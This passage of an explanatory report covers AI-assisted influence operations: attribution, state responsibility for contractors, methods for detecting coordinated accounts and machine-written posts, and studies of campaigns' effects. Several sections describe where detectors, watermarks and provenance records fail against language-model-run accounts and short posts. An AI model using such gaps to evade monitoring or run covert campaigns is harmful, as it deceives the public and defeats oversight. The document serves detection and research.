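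Governments can combine public data with intercepted messages and reports from informants, sometimes quickly. In October 2024, a video appeared that seemed to show someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. A day later, three US agencies announced that Russians had made it.

The US government then closed or cut most of the units that did this work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation. In April the State Department shut its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would close the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions to other offices. The administration argued that some of these units had helped censor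 Americans and that others duplicated existing work.

US officials still talk about foreign operations, and some helped The New York Times with its 2026 investigation of AI agents on social media. But AI companies, social media platforms and European institutions produced the detailed public cases from 2026 described here. Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish such reports as regularly as social media companies do. Those reports would help, but they can't replace an agency that can intercept an operator's orders.

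Palmertz warns that when investigators publish an attribution, some operators may take the exposure as a sign that their campaign is working and put more money into it.

### Most incidents have no named operator

The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the remaining 65% to anyone, although it says they show signs of coordination with accounts or websites linked to Russia or China.

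The EEAS also classified about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often. Governments openly ran or controlled 9.5% of them, and another 4.5% were covert channels with links to a state. The other 86% were "state-aligned", meaning they behaved in line with a state's interests but the EEAS could not attribute them. Some are probably secret state outlets, but others may belong to contractors or to people who sincerely agree with Moscow or Beijing, so the EEAS is right not to count them all as Russian or Chinese.

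The sample is not representative, and some operators may be better at hiding than others, so these percentages do not show that Russia is five times as active as China.

Investigators can link incidents even when they can't name the operator. The French agency VIGINUM developed the idea of an "information manipulation set", a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that seem to belong to one actor, who may be unknown. DFRLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) presents a study of how to use these sets to attribute and disrupt operations. EU DisinfoLab, which ran the working group behind the study, says that teams often report the same operation more than once, which makes the problem look bigger than it is. A shared label lets them see that they are describing the same operation.

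### When a state is responsible for its contractors

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes influence operations that outsource their work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries. Outsourcing makes the operator harder to find and can also protect the client legally after investigators have found the connection.

International law treats the acts of a state's own bodies, such as its army or ministries, as acts of the state. For anyone else, lawyers usually turn to Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under this rule, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". For the International Court of Justice, "control" means effective control of the particular operation in which the wrong occurred. The international tribunal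 for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control", which it developed for organised armed groups.

Article 5 covers companies that a country's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out in *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* that any such authority may be hidden in a classified contract.

A contract that orders a specific campaign could count as an instruction under Article 8, if investigators could obtain it. A vaguer contract might not, and a state can avoid responsibility by supervising its contractors loosely. Mackenzie-Gray Scott gives an example. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly tried to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, with General Dynamics Information Technology as its main contractor. An official review then found that the military had not kept enough control over its contractors.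 This apparent admission of failure could help the government's defence under Article 8.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott would go back to a 1974 draft of the rule, under which the only test was whether the group was in fact acting on behalf of the state. Instructions and control would then be evidence of this, but other evidence could also prove it. The draft fits outsourced operations better, but it might also make a government responsible for fake accounts when it had paid only for ordinary advertising.

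Even if the contractor's acts count as the state's, the state is responsible only if those acts broke one of its international obligations, such as the duty not to intervene in another country's affairs. Neither version of the rule would help in a case like LKM's, where investigators can't name the client.

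## How coordination and machine-written content are detected

Someone has to notice a campaign before investigators can ask who runs it. AI companies can read an operator's prompts, but everyone else has to work from what accounts publish. Some software looks for accounts that act together, and other software looks for machine-produced content. These are separate problems, because volunteers can post the same slogan at the same time without using AI, and a person acting alone can have a chatbot write letters to a newspaper.

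### Comparing accounts

People who have never met rarely behave almost identically online. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, built a general method on this idea, and most later work follows it:

1. Record what each account does, such as which links, hashtags and words it uses, whose posts it shares and when it posts.
2. Give more weight to rare items, since two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that mention a celebrity.
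3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the ties between accounts that are stronger than chance would produce.
5. Look for clusters of accounts that these ties connect.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing a town's planned bus lane. Half of them use the hashtag #buslane, and two blog posts have each been shared by only ten accounts. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. The hashtag gets a weight of ln(1 + 1,000/500) = 1.1, and each blog post gets ln(1 + 1,000/10) = 4.6.

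| | #buslane | First blog post | Second blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Times account A used it | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Times account B used it | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Times account C used it | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying each count by its weight turns account A into the list (6.6, 9.2, 0), B into (3.3, 9.2, 0) and C into (6.6, 0, 9.2). Cosine similarity compares two such lists. It is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. To calculate it, multiply the lists item by item, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths (the length is the square root of the sum of the squares). For A and B:

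(6.6 × 3.3 + 9.2 × 9.2) / (11.3 × 9.8) = 106.4 / 110.7 = 0.96

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| B and C | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Without the weights, all three accounts look alike because they all use the popular hashtag. With them, only A and B do.

### Ruling out chance

Two accounts can be highly similar by coincidence, especially if both are very active, because they use so many popular items that they are bound to overlap. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair with 100,000 simulated pairs that are equally active but pick items at random, favoring popular ones. If 150 of the simulated pairs are at least as similar as A and B, the probability of a match this close by chance is about 151/100,001, or 0.0015.

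This correction can change whether two accounts are judged to be coordinated. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts, each with a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce such a match less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

Even a probability of 0.0015 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, and about 750 of those would be this similar by chance. Investigators can reduce the number of chance matches by combining traces. For example, A and B may also have posted at the same times, which 1% of pairs would do by chance. If the two traces are independent, only seven or eight pairs should match this closely on both by chance. But the traces often aren't independent, since people who follow the same news will post the same links at the same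 time.

Large clusters of similar accounts are more convincing evidence of coordination than single pairs. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts on five traces, including the images they posted, and kept only the strongest ties. The 11 main clusters contained 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 that had any measurable similarity to another account.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine state-backed operations that Twitter had already identified. They report the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best version averaged about 0.75. It scored almost 1 on a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 on an Iranian one, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operation did. It recorded only shared posts, hashtags and links, so it would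 miss accounts that coordinated in other ways. It also needs a fair amount of activity, and in one Chinese operation only 124 of 699 accounts had posted enough to be scored.

### Fans, volunteers and activists

Football fans use the same hashtags and all post when someone scores. Campaign volunteers get an email with a link and a suggested message, and many of them post it that evening. Both groups will form tight clusters with ties stronger than chance would produce. The method correctly detects that they don't act independently, but this doesn't mean the accounts are fake.

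Pacheco and colleagues found such a group in data from the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one October day had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that messaged President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The researchers also warn that strangers post identical text when they use the share buttons on news websites.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes a community of activists holding a protest who were so tightly coordinated that a test of coordination alone would have classed them as malicious. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that false alarms also occurred when people were reacting to real events, such as breaking news.

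Platforms usually act against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means groups of fake or misleading accounts that secretly act together. The similarity network shows only whether accounts act together. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the people behind the accounts are who they say they are.

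### Accounts run by language models

In the tests so far, methods that look for similarity have often still worked against language models, even though the models can write every post differently. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content, mixed with the same number of genuine accounts. It also tested them on 32 state campaigns. The F1 score in this table combines the share of flagged accounts that belonged to the campaign with the share of the campaign's accounts that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

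| What the method compares | ChatGPT botnet | State campaigns (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts accounts share | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Which hashtags they use | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| When they post | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| How their behaviour changes over time | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The botnet's accounts wrote their own text but kept sharing the same posts at similar times. The state campaigns used a wider range of tactics and were harder to detect. Half the accounts in each test were genuine, so a method that flagged every account would score about 0.67. By that standard, the first two methods were useless against the average state campaign.

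The last method, which Ariyarathne and colleagues developed, did best on the state campaigns. But it was trained on other accounts from the same campaign, so it is better suited to finding the rest of a known operation than to discovering a new one. The botnet was also easy to detect, because researchers had found it through posts in which the accounts revealed that they were AI.

For a harder test, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) planted campaigns written by a language model in data from 195 real Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. The stories were invented and never posted on Telegram. Methods that looked for one particular trace, such as copied text, found only the campaigns that left it. A method that compared the meaning of posts found every campaign that pushed its story often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It did poorly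 on campaigns that pushed their story less often, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

To catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, the method also had to flag about 17% of genuine channels, and these errors fell unfairly on some political communities. It flagged 30% of the genuine channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of the groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable. The difference is likely because channels that mostly relay the same few sources resemble one another, and some communities have more of them.

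Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well. Every method failed in this simulation, mainly because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Channels on real platforms could also become more alike if most people come to write with the same few models. Some ordinary channels in the simulation repeated the campaign's story, and the method flagged many of these too, because it could not distinguish the campaign's members from the people they had influenced.

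Coordination among AI accounts doesn't prove that anyone is giving them orders. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network in which ten AI agents promoted a political candidate to forty others. When the ten agents knew who their allies were, they coordinated almost as closely as when they held regular discussions and voted on strategy.

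### Detecting machine-written text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure this predictability directly. Others are models trained on many examples of human and AI writing. A third approach, which worked badly until recently, is to show the text to a leading chatbot and ask who wrote it.

The best detectors now identify long AI-written texts with few errors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also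 found that Pangram rarely flags human text. It flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common.

Cheaper detectors can be far less accurate. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Accuracy also depends on language. In a test on languages other than English, Pangram caught only about 71% of the AI texts.

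Detectors also disagree about text that a person wrote and a machine edited. One benchmark used by Desai and colleagues counts a text as AI prose even if a model changed only 2% of its words, while Pangram ignores such light edits. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both wrongly labelled very few of them "AI", but made many more mistakes when "mixed" labels were also counted. A "mixed" result is therefore poor grounds for accusing anyone of using AI.

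### Why short posts are harder

A twenty-word post gives a detector little to measure. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users, replying in the same discussions with posts of about the same length, averaging around 150 characters. They tested existing detectors and trained new ones on these imitations, then tried both on posts from the ChatGPT botnet that Ariyarathne and colleagues studied. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

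| | Single imitated post | Single botnet post | Whole botnet account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detectors | 0.60–0.70 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Best new detectors | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.94–0.99 |

The new detectors score very well on posts like those they were trained on but are mediocre on real ones. An older detector has the same problem. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reported that it was about 94% accurate on texts under 150 characters from its own benchmark, but its AUC on single botnet posts was only 0.62. A detector's score on its makers' data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a real campaign.

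Judging a whole account works much better, because small signs add up. With 20 posts per account, one of the new detectors reached an AUC of about 0.97. These bots dated from 2023 and had revealed themselves, so current ones may be harder to spot. Trokhymovych and colleagues didn't test the newest commercial detectors or leading chatbots, which might do better. They say nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

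Some researchers leave out short posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which measured AI text on Reddit, counted only posts and comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words). This makes its findings more reliable, but most social media posts and comments are shorter.

### Watermarks

A developer can make detection easier by building a hidden signal into a model's text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a "green" set and the rest, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The split looks random to anyone without the rule. Readers don't notice the change, but someone who knows the rule can check for the signal by counting the green words.

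Ordinary text will contain some green words by chance. If the green set holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T words should have about γT of them. The test measures how far the actual number, g, exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The bottom half of the formula is the standard deviation of the count in text without a watermark. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 words has 130 green ones, when chance would give about 100:

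z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 = 4.2

If the count follows a bell curve, text without the watermark would score this high about once in 90,000 times, so the watermark is almost certainly there. A 20-word post with the same proportion of green words has 13 of them and scores only 3/2.24 = 1.3, which plenty of human posts would match.

The bell curve is also only an approximation. It puts the chance of 13 or more green words out of 20 at 9%, but the exact figure is 13%. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test raises more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. Part of the reason is that some words go together more often than chance would suggest. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that, because of this, scores for text without a watermark didn't follow the expected curve. A company that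 uses the test should therefore set its threshold by running the test on a lot of ordinary text.

A watermark can be strong evidence that a particular model produced a text. Many models don't add watermarks, so the lack of one is only weak evidence about where a text came from.

### Signed records

Another approach is to attach a record of where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. A camera, editing program or AI model that follows the standard adds this record to each picture, video or document. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* requires the record to include how the file was created, for instance by a generative AI model. The software then signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can check whether the record has changed since.

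The signature proves who signed the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, just as a reader might trust a caption from a known news agency more than one from a stranger. C2PA (2025) also acknowledges that a record can be incomplete, because someone may alter a file with software that doesn't update the record.

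These records are most useful when an honest source wants to prove that something is real. A news agency can sign its photographs, and readers can then check that a picture came from the agency. The records are less useful for exposing a dishonest source, because a picture without one may be a fake or may have come from an old phone.

### When most alarms are false

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 1% of posts on a platform are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts:

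| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged posts (32%) are machine-written. Human posts outnumber machine-written ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on human posts produces most of the flags.

The share of flagged posts that are actually machine-written depends heavily on how common such posts are and how often the detector flags human ones by mistake. If 30% of posts were machine-written, about 95% of the flagged ones would be. If AI posts stayed at 1% but the detector flagged only 0.01% of human posts, as the best ones do on long English documents, about 99% of its flags would be correct. False flags are therefore the most serious problem for short posts, where detectors make more mistakes, and on platforms where few people use AI.

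Searches for coordinated accounts run into the same problem. Comparing posting times found the whole ChatGPT botnet but also wrongly flagged about 1% of the genuine accounts. That error rate matters little in a test where half the accounts are bots, but on a platform with 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belonged to the botnet, the method would flag those 100 and about 1,000 genuine accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that tests often make detectors look better than they are by comparing bots with randomly chosen users. Very active genuine users are a fairer comparison because detectors are likely to mistake them for bots.

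### What a positive result proves

A reliable positive result shows that a machine wrote some or all of the text, but not that the text is false or that anyone meant to deceive. American newspapers often use AI and rarely disclose it (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025), and many university applicants have AI write their essays. Someone writing in a second language may use a chatbot to correct every post. Even undisclosed AI use is too common among ordinary writers to be a sign of an influence operation.

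Detecting machine-written text doesn't identify the operator either. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models. This could tell an investigator which company to ask for records, but millions of people use those models. For texts from eight other developers, several of which release open models, the chatbots they tested named the right developer at most 35% of the time.

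Leading models can sometimes name a human author as well. Given a single comment by a very active Reddit user, Claude Fable 5.2 produced the right username 69% of the time. This might occasionally expose an operator who has also written a lot in public, but it could just as easily expose an anonymous dissident. The model must have seen the person's writing before. Another model, Opus 5.5, could not name the author of any of the 91 stories by unknown writers, and most people who write posts for an influence operation are probably unknown too.

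Text that a detector classes as human-written can still come from an influence operation. Local people wrote much of the material from the Russian-run Social Research Center, so even a perfect detector would have classed it as human-written.

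## How to estimate what a campaign changed and how much AI added

Investigators can detect a campaign, name its operator and show that a machine wrote its posts without learning whether it changed anyone's mind. To learn that, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the campaign. Studies of the best-known campaign, Russia's fake Twitter accounts, found no clear direct effect on American voters, but they would have missed several kinds of indirect effect. There is even less evidence on how much AI adds to a campaign's effect.

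### Two comparisons

Suppose a town holds a referendum on its new bus lane, and an operator uses AI to run fake accounts against it. Imagine that we could see how the town would vote in three situations:

| What the operator does | Vote against the bus lane |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Runs the campaign with hired writers | 51.5% |
| Runs the campaign with AI | 52% |

The campaign used AI, and 52% voted against the bus lane. Without the campaign, 50% would have, so it moved the vote by 2 points. If the operator would otherwise have hired writers, who would have moved the vote by 1.5 points, AI added half a point. But if the operator couldn't have afforded writers and would have given up, AI added the full 2 points. An estimate of what AI added therefore depends on what this operator would have done without it, which often only the operator knows.

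### Why views and likes don't measure effect

Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on social media. Facebook said 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content, and Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months.

A view may only mean that a post moved across someone's screen for half a second. Likes often come from people who already agreed, and an angry reply counts as engagement too. Operators can also buy views, and some exaggerate in their own reports. Even a real rise in support during a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because support might have risen anyway.

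### Russian accounts on Twitter

The best study of Russia's 2016 influence campaign compared people's Twitter feeds with changes in their opinions. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users about their views in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

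In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most users had far fewer, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

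Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. Their best estimate of the posts' effect on support for Trump among these users was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

The researchers compare the upper end of that range, 0.78 points, with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but the comparison needs two corrections. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the same share of Wisconsin's voters used it and the posts affected only those users, the posts could have changed the margin by at most about 0.78 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.33 points, less than half of what Hillary Clinton needed there.

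This is good evidence against a large direct effect, but it isn't proof. Nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, so people who had many of them in their feeds may have been changing their minds for other reasons. One percent of the sample is only 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of very heavy exposure. On the issues, it could generally rule out only effects larger than 0.2 SD, which is about six times the effect of the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested.

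Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had earlier come to a similar conclusion on weaker evidence in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*. In October and November 2017, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. About 19% had interacted with the Russian accounts at some point, for example by following one or liking its posts. These interactions made up on average only 0.1% of their Twitter activity, and were most common among people who mostly followed politicians and commentators from their own side.

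The researchers measured six outcomes, including dislike of the other party and political ideology, and found no significant effect on any of them. But the main comparison included only 44 people who had first interacted with a Russian account between the two surveys. By a rough calculation that ignores the study's control variables, this comparison had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD. A single open conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by about that much in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Bail and colleagues also looked at a longer period with 213 such people and again found no significant effect, but they could measure only ideology for that period.

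### What the Twitter studies could not exclude

Neither study covered Facebook or Instagram, where the Internet Research Agency was also active. The studies also couldn't measure the effect of the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats in 2016, which most voters learned about from the news rather than from fake accounts.

Effects that pass through journalists and politicians are particularly hard to detect with these methods. Trump's sons Eric and Donald Jr. and his campaign manager, Kellyanne Conway, posted material from one account that was probably Russian. If a false story starts on such an account and reaches television, people with no Russian posts in their feeds hear it too. Comparing them with people who had many such posts could show no difference, even if the story changed both groups' minds.

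Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used a natural experiment to look for these wider effects. The Russian accounts posted about 35% less on Russian public holidays, which have no obvious connection to American politics. On those days in the two years before the 2016 election, the Democrats' chance of winning on the betting site PredictIt was about 1 percentage point higher than on the days around them. American holidays had no such effect. If a 35% drop in posts moved the odds by 1 point, stopping the posts altogether might have moved them by about 3.

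This result is interesting but weak. It depends on 15 holidays. The researchers found no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, though they had only eight holidays to test, all very early in that race. The odds also measure the chance of winning, not the share of the vote, and in a close race a tiny change in expected votes can move the odds by a point. Traders may have reacted to the mood on Twitter while voters did not.

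### Romania's annulled election

Courts sometimes have to act before anyone has measured a campaign's effect. The Rio Times' *Why Romania's Court Cancelled a Presidential Election* (2026) describes the best-known case. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known outsider, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that spread largely on TikTok. Two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI. It did not estimate how many votes these had changed.

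Georgescu won 22.9% of the vote, and the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off, won just under 19.2%. The improper campaigning would have had to add between about 2.5 and 3.8 points to Georgescu's share to get him into the run-off, depending on where those votes would otherwise have gone. That is far more than a typical political advertisement achieves, but most advertisements promote candidates voters already know. An effect of that size is possible for an unknown candidate, but no one has shown whether it happened.

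The court didn't necessarily need this number. Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reports that Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said in November 2026 that the election was annulled because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence. A country can enforce a spending rule without proving that the money changed the result, just as sports officials can disqualify a runner for doping without proving that she would otherwise have lost. Still, the size of the effect seems relevant to whether breaking the rule justifies cancelling a national election.

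According to Neag (2026), in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate*, money that the National Liberal Party had provided for its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, ended up paying for a campaign that helped Georgescu. Prosecutors opened a case in 2024 after a complaint from an agency involved, Kensington Communication, and were still working on it in December 2026. An estimate of what "the Russian campaign" changed could therefore include the effect of a Romanian party's money, though Russia may still have been involved in other parts of the campaign.

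### From one percentage point to an election result

Suppose 40% of voters use an AI assistant that quietly favours one candidate, and this raises her share of their votes by 1 percentage point. Her share of the whole vote rises by 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points, so in a race between two candidates the margin changes by 0.8 points. That would have been just enough to change the result in Wisconsin in 2016.

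The 1 point in this example comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7. Putting the two ends of the interval through the same calculation gives very different elections:

| Effect on the assistant's users (points) | Change in vote share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
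| 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

So the assistant might have slightly hurt the candidate, or it might have given her a lead that would decide most close races. The experiment's more precise attitude scale pointed to a small effect in the intended direction, which makes the first row less likely than the table suggests. The uncertainty is still too large to say whether such an assistant would decide an election.

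The example also assumes that an effect on opinions about basic income would carry over to candidates. The chatbot in the experiment always argued against the user's view, but an assistant that favours one candidate would also talk to people who already support her, and it can't win new votes from them. If half of its users already support her, the figures in the table fall by about half.

### What AI adds to propaganda

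An experiment from before ChatGPT shows how different the results of the two comparisons can be. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who hadn't read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read one of the originals.

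The AI propaganda raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, but agreement was 3.9 points lower than with the propagandists' own articles. When a person improved the AI's instructions and picked the best of three versions, agreement rose to 52.7%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are now mainly useful for showing how much the choice of baseline matters.

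*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) offers rare evidence from a real operation, DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few sources, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Then it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant against Ukraine and the Democrats. The researchers could date the change because some of the software's instructions and notes appeared in the published text. Some of the notes showed that the operators used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to decide which ones to rewrite.

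After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busy period earlier in the year. The researchers chose that period because output had dropped in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The site's mix of subjects also shifted toward guns, crime and foreign affairs. Some of this reflected the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, but the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Their main measure of breadth rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it averages how many topics each article mixes together, so it could rise without the site as a whole covering more topics. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage had broadened.

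Wack and colleagues had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets were persuasive, and the difference between them was not significant. Readers also found the site equally credible. Professional writers at other outlets wrote the earlier articles, so AI matched skilled writers. Articles the operators wrote themselves in English might have been much easier to beat.

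The study can't show that AI caused all of these changes, since the operators may have hired staff or changed their plans at the same time. A comparison with similar sites that did not adopt AI would have helped isolate its effect. More articles don't necessarily mean more harm. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real, while the damage came from about a dozen invented stories, such as one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story.

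By contrast, CyberScoop reported that Meta's analysts had seen little genuine sharing of fake news sites linked to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that experimented with AI.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic assesses uplift by how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It introduced this approach in the hacking section of its September 2026 report. In hacking, all three are closely related to harm. For example, a hacker who breaks into 200 companies instead of 20 has probably done much more damage.

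Output and harm are much less closely linked in persuasion. Claude helped the operator in Bangladesh produce far more false news, far faster, but the stories apparently didn't reach a wide audience, so the added harm may have been close to zero.

Uplift can also mean lower costs. At its height, the Internet Research Agency's US operation published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400 people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A handful of people with a chatbot could probably match that output now. If the Twitter studies are right, this smaller team would save a lot of money but change few votes. Lower costs could also bring in operators who would otherwise never have started, and the right comparison for their campaigns is no campaign at all.

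For an established operator, the right baseline is usually an older method. Operators have long posted the same message from many accounts because repetition makes a claim seem truer. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers whether AI could strengthen this method by rewording the message each time. The uplift from AI is then whatever the rewording adds to the effect of plain copying.

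An operator who used Claude might otherwise have done the same work with a rival's model, so Claude can add much less to a campaign than AI as a whole does.

### Effects on trust and on critics

A campaign may do harm even if it changes no votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's largest effect in 2016 may have come from convincing Americans that its campaign had succeeded, which led some of them to doubt that the election was legitimate. Comparing Twitter users who saw Russian posts with those who didn't can't detect this effect, because both groups read the same news about Russian interference.

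The response to a campaign can also cause distrust. Two years after the annulment in Romania, the nationalist party AUR presented a report attacking the annulment, and the president's office replied that the report added nothing new to the legal debate (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). To measure the full effect on trust, researchers would have to separate the effect of the campaign from that of the court's response.

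Studies of voters also miss the people a campaign frightens into silence. If fake accounts send a journalist hundreds of threats, she may stop writing about a minister. The public then never reads the articles she would have written, and a survey would find that the threats had changed nobody's opinion of him. Researchers could look for this effect by counting how often targeted journalists publish before and after an attack, and comparing the change with that of similar colleagues who were not attacked.

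The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named another indirect effect the "liar's dividend". When people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of one of her rallies.

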